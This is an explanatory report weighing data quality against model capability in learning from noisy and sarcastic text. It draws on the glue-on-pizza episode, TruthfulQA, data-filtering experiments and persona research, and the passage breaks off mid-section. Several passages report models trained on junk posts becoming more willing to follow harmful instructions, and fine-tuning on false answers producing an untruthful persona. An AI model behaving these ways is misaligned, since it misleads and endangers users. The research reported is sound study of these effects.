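# Data quality or model capability: what limits learning from noisy and sarcastic human text

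## What noisy and sarcastic text is, and how models learn from it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by predicting text. People wrote most of that text for other purposes, as encyclopedia articles, news, manuals, forum threads or jokes. Some of it is wrong, some isn't meant literally, and some is irrelevant to the question it responds to. Developers can improve the text by removing bad documents, correcting answers and writing new material, or they can build a more capable model and rely on it to learn well from messy text. Both approaches are expensive, and researchers disagree about which helps more.

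### One question, four answers

Suppose somebody asks on a cooking forum how to stop the cheese sliding off a pizza, and four people reply.

| Kind of answer | Reply |
|---|---|
| Correct | Use less sauce, and let the pizza rest a few minutes before cutting it. |
| Wrong | Add more sauce, because the moisture holds the cheese down. |
| Sarcastic | Mix some non-toxic glue into the sauce. |
| Obtuse | Ask the shop for a little plastic stand that keeps the lid off the cheese. |

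The glue reply is a real example, which Google's search engine gave as advice in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted the advice, which specified "about 1/8 cup" of glue. The technology news site 404 Media traced the tip to a Reddit post that was then 11 years old.

Noise is any part of the training text that misstates what developers want a model to learn from it, so what counts as noise depends on the model's purpose. For anyone building a cooking assistant, every reply except the correct one is noise, but the glue joke is good data for a model of how people talk on forums.

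A single wrong reply doesn't show whether the error is random or systematic. If a hundred people get the question wrong in a hundred ways (a colder oven, wetter dough, older cheese), the error is random. If sixty of them recommend more sauce because it sounds plausible, the error is systematic. Random errors are spread without pattern over many wrong answers, so the right answer can still be the most common, but a systematic error can make one wrong answer more common than the right one.

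Sarcasm is saying something other than what one means, often the opposite, usually to mock. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) reports that most scholars treat it as a form of irony. An older theory held that an ironic remark means the reverse of its literal content. That fits "I just love when you test my patience" but not the glue reply, whose author wasn't sincerely advising anyone to leave glue out. A later theory in the same survey explains the glue reply better. It holds that an ironic speaker echoes a thought or a way of talking while tacitly disowning it, as the glue reply echoes a helpful kitchen tip. So a reader or program that recognizes the joke and reverses its meaning still gets no advice about cheese.

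The cues to sarcasm often lie outside the sentence. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) locates them in context, tone of voice, linguistic patterns and shared knowledge. Its example is "Oh, great, another meeting!", which is probably sarcastic if the speaker is known to dislike meetings. Even writers' own labels are unreliable. Zeng and Li cite a manual check of tweets tagged #sarcasm in which trained linguists found as few as 16% to be unambiguously sarcastic.

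The plastic-stand reply is an obtuse example, one whose author misunderstood the question or missed its point. Everything in the reply is true, so a fact-checker would pass it even though it doesn't fit the question.

Machine-learning researchers use a narrower term, label noise, for wrong answers or categories attached to training examples. It does far more harm than sloppy writing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models learned to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. One of them, Qwen2, has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights). Flipping 40% of the labels cut its accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, while typing errors at the same rate left it at 94.2%. Model size alone did not determine how much damage the flipped labels did. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, dropped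 only to 85.1%, but GPT-2, the smallest of the three, dropped to 75.5% and so still beat Qwen2. All three models are old and small by the standards of 2026.

### Tokens, prediction and loss

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the running example of Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, and so on down the vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes the cross-entropy loss:

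loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the observed token)

Take the opening "To keep the cheese on, thicken the sauce with", and suppose a half-trained model gives "flour" a probability of 0.60 and "glue" 0.01. If the document continues with "flour", the loss is −ln 0.60, about 0.51. If it continues with "glue" as a joke, the loss is −ln 0.01, about 4.61. Training then uses the gradient to adjust the weights to lower the loss, which after the joke means making "glue" more probable. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or what the writer meant. Jurafsky and Martin likewise say that the training algorithms they describe have no way to enforce that the generated text is correct.

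Averaged over many documents, the effect is to match frequencies. Say 95 documents in 100 continue with "flour" and five with "glue", and the model can't tell the two groups apart. The lowest average loss it can reach is about 0.20, and it gets there by assigning exactly 0.95 and 0.05. A model that gave "glue" only 0.001 and "flour" the rest would be the better cook, but its average loss would be worse, about 0.35. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the general objective as

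L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[−log p̂(x)]

where p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ the model's approximation to it. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, errors included. They file copied mistakes under the old programmers' heading of "garbage in, garbage out".

They also prove that models trained this way would make errors even if every training sentence were true, so cleaning the data cannot fix everything. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, because it has no pattern for working out an arbitrary date.

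The flour-and-glue calculation assumed that the model can't tell the two groups of documents apart. Suppose all five "glue" sentences come from joking forum threads and all 95 "flour" sentences come from recipes. A model that can detect the difference can give "glue" a probability near zero in a recipe and near one in a joke thread, which lowers its average loss from 0.20 towards zero. So the same training objective that leads a weak model to mix the joke into its cooking advice favours keeping the two separate in a stronger model. Much of the dispute is about how well real models make this separation, and what happens when a user asks the question without a forum thread to mark the joke.

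In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that publishes its training data along with its models, interprets the loss in a way that makes noise look less alarming. Each token is a label for the text before it, so a document containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label among many right ones. The team therefore left most of its machine-written mathematics and code unchecked, because a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of tokens of valid steps. The argument is good for long documents with small errors, but weaker for a one-line reply about glue, where the single bad token contains all the advice.

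### Where human text enters

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Four of the K2-Horizon models each trained on 22 trillion tokens from sources including web crawls, Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites, Hacker News and chat logs. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's training text were synthetic (written by other models), so human errors now also reach models indirectly, through text that other models wrote.

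Developers usually start by filtering out documents they judge to be of low quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a popular method, which trains a classifier to tell ordinary web text from a small high-quality set and keeps only the documents that score best. The K2 Team combined three such scores to sort 7.75 billion web documents into five tiers, and the top tier held about 15% of the tokens. These scores measure how closely a document resembles well-regarded writing, so a document that is fluent but false can still score highly.

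Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In *K2-Horizon* this stage used 250 to 330 billion tokens, one or two percent of the pretraining total. The plastic-stand reply would cause harm at this stage, which is meant to teach the model which answer goes with which question.

Training on human preference labels usually comes next. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. The noise here is in the labellers' judgement, since they may take the joke literally or prefer the confident reply about extra sauce.

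In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks the outcome or a second model trained on preference labels. Human text enters indirectly, through the tasks and the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the scorer rewards the wrong behaviour.

Finally, a model can read text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This happened in the glue episode, the most famous case of an AI falling for a joke. Google said in a post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, that the feature does not simply generate answers from training data but draws on top search results. Some of those results were sarcastic forum posts. Another answer, about how many rocks to eat, came from a satirical article republished by a geological software company, on a question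 that almost no serious page discusses. In the glue episode, the model therefore failed to recognise a joke on the page it was reading, and the joke need not have been in its training text. Google's remedies were still largely changes to the data. It limited satire and humour, and cut back on user-written content where it could mislead.

Jurafsky and Martin note that worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's performance even when their answers are wrong, apparently because the examples mainly convey the task and the format.

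### What "binding constraint" means

A model needs both good data and capability, so the question of which matters more has no answer. We can instead ask which factor is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose improvement would raise the model's score most while the others stay fixed. If S(q, m) is the score given data quality q and capability m, we compare the gain from a small step in q with the gain from a small step in m, ideally steps of equal cost.

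The scores below are invented. "Better data" means data one step up in quality from wherever the developer starts, and "larger model" means a model one step up in size.

| Starting point | Score now | With better data | With a larger model | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text, small model | 50 | 62 | 56 | Data |
| Noisy text, large model | 56 | 80 | 58 | Data |
| Clean text, small model | 62 | 64 | 80 | Model |
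| Clean text, large model | 80 | 85 | 84 | Data, barely |

A developer with clean text and a small model should use a larger model, and one with noisy text should clean it. These recommendations don't contradict each other. The gains from cleaner text and a larger model also aren't additive. Starting from noisy text and a small model, making both changes raises the score by 30 points, while making each change alone raises it by 12 and 6. The remaining 12 points come only from combining the changes, so they can't be credited to either one.

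The best mixture of pretraining text for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. The K2 Team compared mixtures on models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one heavy in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 across 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for one heavy in web text. The team then used small training runs to predict scores at about 31 billion parameters, and the order reversed, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the other. The scores for the larger size are only predictions, and the mixtures differ more in the kind of text than in how noisy it is.

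### Three positions and where they part

One position is that data quality is the limit. On this view, a model fits the text it receives, so improving the text helps more than improving the model. A second position is that capability is the limit, because a strong enough model can tell jokes and errors from sincere statements and learn something from each. A third is that the limit depends on the kind of error, because random errors average out with enough examples, while systematic ones remain even with more data and larger models.

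They disagree on five points of fact.

- Whether errors cancel. This depends on how much of the noise in real text is random, and on whether sarcasm, which tends to repeat popular jokes, behaves like systematic error.
- Whether models recognise errors. Recognition here means a model's ability to say, when shown a text, that it is sarcastic or false. Filtering may undermine it: Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on text filtered for toxicity are worse at detecting toxicity.
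- Whether recognition protects. A model might correctly call the glue reply a joke when asked, and still become more likely to recommend glue after training on it.
- Whether damage spreads. Training on bad cooking advice might spoil only the cooking advice, or it might change how the model answers questions about medicine.
- Whether scale helps. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. Yet in *It's All Training* (2026), a 600-million-parameter model trained on synthetic text beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points. The two results are compatible, because deleting documents from a fixed pool is a different thing from writing better ones.

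## The case that data quality is the limit

People who think data quality is the limit point out that a model lowers its training loss by matching the frequencies in its training text, whether or not the text is true. A better predictor should therefore copy a common error more faithfully than a worse one. On this view, the only remedies are better text or training that rewards something other than imitating the web.

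### Imitative falsehoods

The best-known version of this argument is in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which separates two reasons why a model might answer falsely. Asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had learned multiplication badly, and a better model would make fewer such mistakes. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 said you may develop arthritis. Many people believe this, so the answer is a good prediction of human text. *TruthfulQA* calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood under the training text. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to produce more of these.

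To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 70% of the web pages that answer the knuckle question wrongly say that cracking causes arthritis. A weak model might give that answer a probability of 0.3 and spread the rest over vague continuations, while a perfect predictor would give it 0.7. If models always output their most likely continuation, as they did in the TruthfulQA tests, the perfect predictor will give the wrong answer every time, even though only 70% of the pages do.

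The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

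That example also shows a weakness of the scoring. Vague answers and "No comment" count as truthful, so small models got credit for uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness was no help. The researchers had discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against it, but GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used in the selection, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions probably doesn't explain the trend.

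### How later models score

The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), written by the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones. It judges that the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. That model is now several generations old, so the benchmark probably has little left to measure in frontier models.

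The authors attribute much of the performance to post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining. Models with only pretraining score well below chat models of similar general ability. Larger models now seem to do better even without post-training, but the authors are unsure how far this holds when models write their own answers.

Post-training supports the data side, because it depends on chosen examples and human judgements, which are better data. Lin and colleagues expected in 2021 that fine-tuning would help more than size alone. The improvement in models without post-training is harder for the data side to explain, because by the simple argument from the loss they should have got worse. This may be because stronger models have learned which sorts of page repeat superstitions. But developers have also changed their training text since 2021, so comparing old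 models with new ones doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

Exact scores on TruthfulQA are somewhat suspect. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. A revised version, made in response, offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that still picks the true answer 68.9% of the time on this version without seeing the question, using six surface features such as length and hedging. The most useful clue is negation, which opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. Removing the most revealing pairs lowered the classifier's score to 52.2% and left the ranking of 14 open models largely unchanged, so the order of models on TruthfulQA is probably more reliable than their absolute scores.

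### Gains from filtering at fixed compute

TruthfulQA tests for errors that models copy from their training text, but measuring the effect of improving that text requires experiments that change only the data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a public testbed for such experiments. Researchers select documents from a common pool of web text, then use the same code to train a model of a set size on a set number of tokens. The main score, Core, averages 22 tasks and is rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

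The table gives results for models with 1.4 billion parameters. All the filters start from web text already screened with simple rules for spam and duplicates.

| How documents were chosen | Core score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Removing documents with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier using a neural network's text features | 27.2 |
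| Asking a language model whether the document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Text that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Text where a small model ranks the right words highly | 29.2 |
| Simple word-based classifier (fastText) | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than no filter, so developers can't assume that filtering will help. The choice of reference text, the examples of "good" writing that the classifier learns from, also matters. A model with 6.9 billion parameters got a Core score of 35.7 when the classifier that filtered its training data used Wikipedia as the reference. The score was 41.0 with the most useful reference, which combined instruction-and-answer examples with high-scoring posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a forum on Reddit, the site that the glue joke came from.

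The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, also beat FineWeb-Edu, another heavily filtered collection. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on each. The FineWeb-Edu model had a Core score of 41.9 after 280 billion tokens. The DCLM-Baseline model reached 44.1 after 140 billion, so the choice of text made more difference than doubling the training run. They also deleted text that matched questions and answer options from two of the benchmarks, and scores on those benchmarks didn't fall.

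The same experiments allow a rough comparison between better data and a larger model. At 1.4 billion parameters, switching from RefinedWeb, an older and more lightly filtered dataset, to DCLM-Baseline raised Core from 25.1 to 31.1. Keeping RefinedWeb and moving to 6.9 billion parameters, with proportionally more tokens, raised it from 25.1 to 36.9. The larger model gained about twice as much but needed about 24 times the training compute. Running a fastText classifier takes little compute, so better data gave a much larger gain per unit of compute in this comparison.

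The design favours filtering in one respect. The pool for the 6.9-billion-parameter models held 7.85 trillion tokens, and the standard training run used 138 billion, so researchers could discard nine documents in ten and still have enough text. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text when the pool is fixed and training goes on long enough. Li and colleagues also trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters and could not explore in depth how much results vary between repeated runs.

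### What the filters select

Filtering a web crawl with a classifier can improve a model's test scores without making the model better at predicting the classifier's reference text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* tests the effect of filtering with models of 350 million parameters, each trained on a different top-ranked slice of a crawl. As the slices got smaller, scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. If the classifier helped by finding pages that resemble its reference text, the models should also have become better at predicting that text. For most reference collections, the loss on that text fell at first and then rose. With two of them, the most selective filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole crawl.

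The explanation is in how the classifier ranks documents. An ideal classifier orders them by a ratio:

r(x) = p<sub>HQ</sub>(x) / p<sub>LQ</sub>(x)

where p<sub>HQ</sub>(x) is the probability of document x in the high-quality reference set and p<sub>LQ</sub>(x) its probability in the ordinary crawl. Suppose an explanation of tides has a probability of three in a million in the reference set and one in a million in the crawl, so its ratio is 3. A bland product description might have ten in a million in both, for a ratio of 1. The product description is more typical of the reference set, but the filter prefers the explanation of tides because the crawl has fewer pages like it.

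Benchmark gains don't prove that filtered data is better, since the filtered text may simply suit the benchmarks. The paper proposes that if one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should predict even the dirtier dataset better than a model trained on the dirtier one. This mostly held for documents with shuffled tokens, where models trained on less shuffled text often did better on more shuffled text than models trained on it directly. Slices of data chosen by classifier score showed no such order. The paper concludes that filtering by classifier score should be seen only as a way to fit the training text to the evaluations.

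The same paper's reply is that filtering works by removing bad text. Reference collections contain mediocre documents too, and failing to predict those matters little. When the researchers split one collection into tenths by classifier score, tighter filtering kept lowering the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. They then kept the best 20% of a crawl to make a reference set large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. The researchers also used the set to train a new classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of the crawl by that classifier's scores reached 53.8% under identical training conditions.

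The reply is convincing as practical advice, and a developer who wants a model to answer science questions should filter the data. It gives much less support to the argument about imitative falsehoods, because a fluent explanation of why knuckle-cracking causes arthritis could still score well.

### A scaling law with a term for quality

Benchmark comparisons show which of two datasets is better, but they don't give an exchange rate between quality and size. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose a formula that does:

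L(N, D, Q) = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/(D<sup>β</sup>Q<sup>γ</sup>) + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Q measures data quality on a scale from just above 0 to 1, and in the experiments it is the fraction of samples left uncorrupted. The other letters are constants to estimate from experiments, including E, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. When Q = 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, a standard 2022 formula for predicting loss from model size and the amount of training data.

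To estimate the effect of Q, Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on deliberately corrupted web text. In each corrupted document, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. They used three amounts of text and seven levels of quality, and ran each combination three times. The table gives average losses on clean test text for some of these runs.

| Training tokens | All documents clean | A quarter corrupted | Half corrupted |
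|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.54 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.67 |

Data quality affects the loss in every row, but having ten times as much text affects it more. Training on a billion tokens with half the documents corrupted gave a far lower loss than training on 100 million clean tokens.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for English-to-German translation. Because both are below 1, it concludes that models are robust to moderate corruption and that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than quality does. The conclusion about effective data seems right for translation but doesn't follow for language modelling. The term D<sup>β</sup>Q<sup>γ</sup> equals (D × Q<sup>γ/β</sup>)<sup>β</sup>, so the effective number of tokens is D × Q<sup>γ/β</sup>. The estimate of β for language modelling is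 also about 0.40, so the exponent on Q is about 1, and corrupting half the documents removes about half the effective data.

So the models are robust in the more limited sense that they learned almost nothing from the corrupted documents but suffered little harm. The fitted formula gives a loss of 3.96 for 500 million clean tokens, nearly the same as the 3.95 measured for a billion tokens with half the documents corrupted. If that holds generally, deleting random garbage from a fixed set of text saves compute without lowering the loss, while replacing it with clean text lowers the loss. This fits the DataComp-LM results, where the pool contained a replacement for every discarded document.

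Each task used only one model size, so the experiments did not measure the size term. To work through an example of the trade-off, we can use the published Chinchilla constants (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28, E = 1.69) and assume that effective data is D × Q, as in the language-modelling runs. Each model below trains on 20 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Loss, clean text | Loss, half the documents corrupted | Size needed to make up the difference |
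|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.58 | 2.69 | 3.2 billion |
| 10 billion | 2.39 | 2.50 | About 380 billion |
| 30 billion | 2.34 | 2.45 | No size is enough |

Corruption adds about 0.115 to the loss in every row. Roughly tripling the size of the smallest model would offset this increase. For the largest model, the whole size term is only 0.111, so even infinite size would not offset it. Data is clearly the limit there, but the problem needn't be data quality, because doubling the number of equally noisy tokens would also offset the increase in all three rows.

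These figures are only as accurate as the borrowed constants. The noise was also close to the least harmful kind, because random token swaps don't consistently favor one wrong answer the way a popular myth does. A corpus of scattered typing errors could get the same single quality score as one that repeats the arthritis claim a million times.

### Junk posts and "brain rot"

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four models that had finished their normal training and trained them further on posts people had written on Twitter/X. They then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests with good answers).

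The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the content definition, a language model labelled posts as junk if they contained, for example, conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or boasts about lifestyle. Its labels agreed with human ones 76% of the time. The junk and comparison sets had the same number of tokens.

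Popular short posts did the most damage. The scores below are for ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, with the models prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | After comparison posts | After popular short posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 |

The headline results come from Llama 3 8B, the worst-affected model. Its score on a task that requires tracking variables through a long text fell from 86.3 to 22.4, and it became more likely to follow harmful instructions. The damage grew with the share of junk in the mixture. But the two Qwen models that started with the best reasoning scores lost only four or five points on the science questions, so the effect depends on the model as well as the text.

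The content definition of junk is closer to noise as this report uses the term, and it gave weaker results. Llama 3 8B scored 67.7 after training on only content junk and 76.6 after training on the comparison set. With 80% junk and 20% good posts it scored 77.6, so that share of good text was enough to remove the effect. Length doesn't fully explain the harm from popular posts, because selecting posts by popularity alone cut the science score by 16.6 points, more than selecting by length alone did.

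After training on popular short posts, Llama 3 8B gave no reasoning before its answer in 84% of its failures. Training on tweets seems to have taught the model to answer briefly more than it taught it false beliefs. Feedback from a stronger model returned the rate of skipped reasoning to about normal, but the damaged model's self-criticism did not improve its answers.

Later training on clean data repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. In the main results, the damaged models did worse than the original by about 20 points on the science questions, 23 on long-text tasks and 27 on harmful requests. The best repaired models were still worse by 17.3, 9 and 17.4 points, so the long-text skills recovered most and the science reasoning hardly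 at all.

The experiment is a poor guide to ordinary pretraining, where junk is mixed with trillions of other tokens. Llama 3 8B had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens. Each set of posts contained only 1.22 million, and the models were trained on it three times in a row after pretraining. The damage also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a tenth of the main experiments' rate, most of the decline disappeared.

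## The case that model capability is the limit

People who think capability is the limit argue that most documents have an author with beliefs and aims, so predicting the next token well requires inferring who is writing and whether they are sincere. A model that can tell recipes from joke threads gets a lower training loss. On this view, it can then predict "glue" as an ingredient in a joke thread without adopting it as cooking advice.

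### A mixture of authors

We can write the argument as a formula:

P(answer | context) = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(k | context) × P(answer | k, context)

Here k is a kind of author, such as sincere or ironic. For each kind, we multiply the probability that the author is of that kind by the probability that such an author would give the answer, then add the results.

Suppose that sincere authors answer the pizza question correctly 90% of the time and ironic authors 5% of the time. If the context is 40% likely to come from a sincere author, the probability of a correct answer is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 39%. If the context is 95% likely to come from a sincere author, the probability is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 86%. The probability rises even though the authors are no more reliable and nobody has corrected any text.

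Even a model that was certain the author was sincere would only reach 90%, because sincere authors also make mistakes. Detecting irony therefore doesn't help a model reject the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because the people who repeat it believe it.

The main objection is that the mixture helps only if the context indicates whether the author is sincere. To raise the probability of a sincere author from 40% to 95%, a model needs evidence that is 28.5 times as likely to come from a sincere author as from an ironic one. A page with an ingredient list and cooking times might provide that. A one-line forum reply written to look like a helpful tip might provide almost no evidence, and then even a perfect predictor would give the correct answer a probability of only 39%. If the ironic authors all make the same joke when they aren't answering correctly, the joke has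 a probability of 57%, and a model that always outputs its most likely answer will always give the joke. Mohri and colleagues found that their large models eventually did best on unfiltered web text, but they also accept that false text could do harm if it looks identical to good text.

The capability side can reply that cues can come from a document's content as well as its style. A model that knows a lot can check one claim and use the result to judge how far to trust the next.

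### Inferring who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used an imaginary encyclopedia to test whether a language model can infer the type of author behind a text. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state halfway through an article could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. Real authors are much harder to sort into types, and Andreas stresses that real models capture only a limited part of what a writer believes or wants.

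Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much a model gains from this kind of inference. In their artificial data, each text contains two factual statements. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both have randomly chosen answers. If there are very many possible answers, inferring from the first statement which case applies lowers the loss on the second by

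H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.20 at ρ = 0.95, the same as in the flour-and-glue example, and is largest at ρ = 0.5, at 0.69.

Small networks trained on this data with ρ = 0.99 memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but their internal states began to separate true texts from false ones only at around 7,500 batches. The separation never appeared when every text was true, which suggests that a model needs some false text to learn the difference.

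The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. It gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the theory, but in this case inferring the author made the model less truthful.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the "true" answer in the artificial data is the one that appears most often for each subject, so a sufficiently popular myth would count as true. Second, there is little evidence that false claims cluster in real documents. In annotated news articles, pairs of events were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels generally mark events that the article itself reports as not having happened, and an accurate article can contain many of those.

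A model might also learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learing may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked each statement with one of two random strings, which stood in for sources. One string marked statements that agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, and the other marked statements that contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new marked statements that had no matching questions. The model was more likely to answer as if a new statement were true when it carried the reliable source's string.

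The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, as we would expect if capability were the limit. It weakened when the strings became less reliable guides, and the models still learned some of the unreliable source's content.

### Selecting the sincere voice

A bare question gives a model few clues about who should answer it, but post-training could supply them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

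In the pizza example, a correct answer is 18 times as likely from a sincere author as from an ironic one. A model that started with a 40% probability that the author is sincere and updated by the rules of probability would reach 92% after one correct example and 99.5% after two. Real training adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't follow these rules exactly, but the arithmetic shows how a modest number of good answers could change behaviour on topics they never mention. In the other direction, Marks and colleagues expect wrong answers to make a malicious or sarcastic character more likely.

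Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested whether truthfulness carries over in this way. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on answers to some TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on factually unrelated ones and on a separate set of common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Other TruthfulQA questions | Separate misconceptions |
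|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 45.3 |

The gain on TruthfulQA is large, and training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four fifths. Part of the gain may come from the benchmark's format, though, because "no" is often the right answer. On the separate questions, training on true answers gained only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. The harm from training on false answers carried over much more clearly. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning can select an untruthful voice than a truthful one.

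A second experiment tested whether models need training text that includes consistently truthful writers. Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations from several simulated writers, using invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some writers were nearly always truthful. The models then predicted that a truthful writer would be right even about an operator that writer had not used in the training data. In the other version, each writer was truthful about different operators, and the models showed no clear tendency to generalize in this way, even though the data contained the right answer for every operator. This is a problem for the view that capability is the limit, because real experts often resemble the writers in the second version, as a good cardiologist may believe nonsense about nutrition.

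In the version with truthful writers, the models' internal states contained both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever kind of writer the text came from. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning only has to change which answer the model outputs, and that is much easier than teaching it the facts.

Prompts can also select whose voice a model imitates. GPT-3 scored 58% on TruthfulQA with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". Andreas notes that it scored about 38% with a default prompt and less than 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. The professor prompt may not have done better partly because the model predicts what its training text suggests a professor would say, and what a professor would say isn't always true.

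There is also evidence that models don't fully separate the voices. Marks and colleagues describe research that found internal features (patterns of activity) that respond to sarcasm in human text. Strengthening those features makes the Assistant sarcastic, so the sarcastic voice is still available after post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters could transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises a related worry, that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers and so may give it values nobody intended. This work counts against the claim that a capable model can predict a character without adopting anything from it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how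 much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

### Models that outplay their sources

Strong models sometimes outperform the weaker supervisors that label their training data, which they could not do if that data capped their performance. Chess is a cleaner test of whether a model can do better than the people whose text it learned from, because players have ratings.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games, using only games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models trained with the 1000 and 1300 limits reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model trained with the 1500 limit did not outperform the players it was trained on.

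The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At temperature τ, the probability of move i becomes

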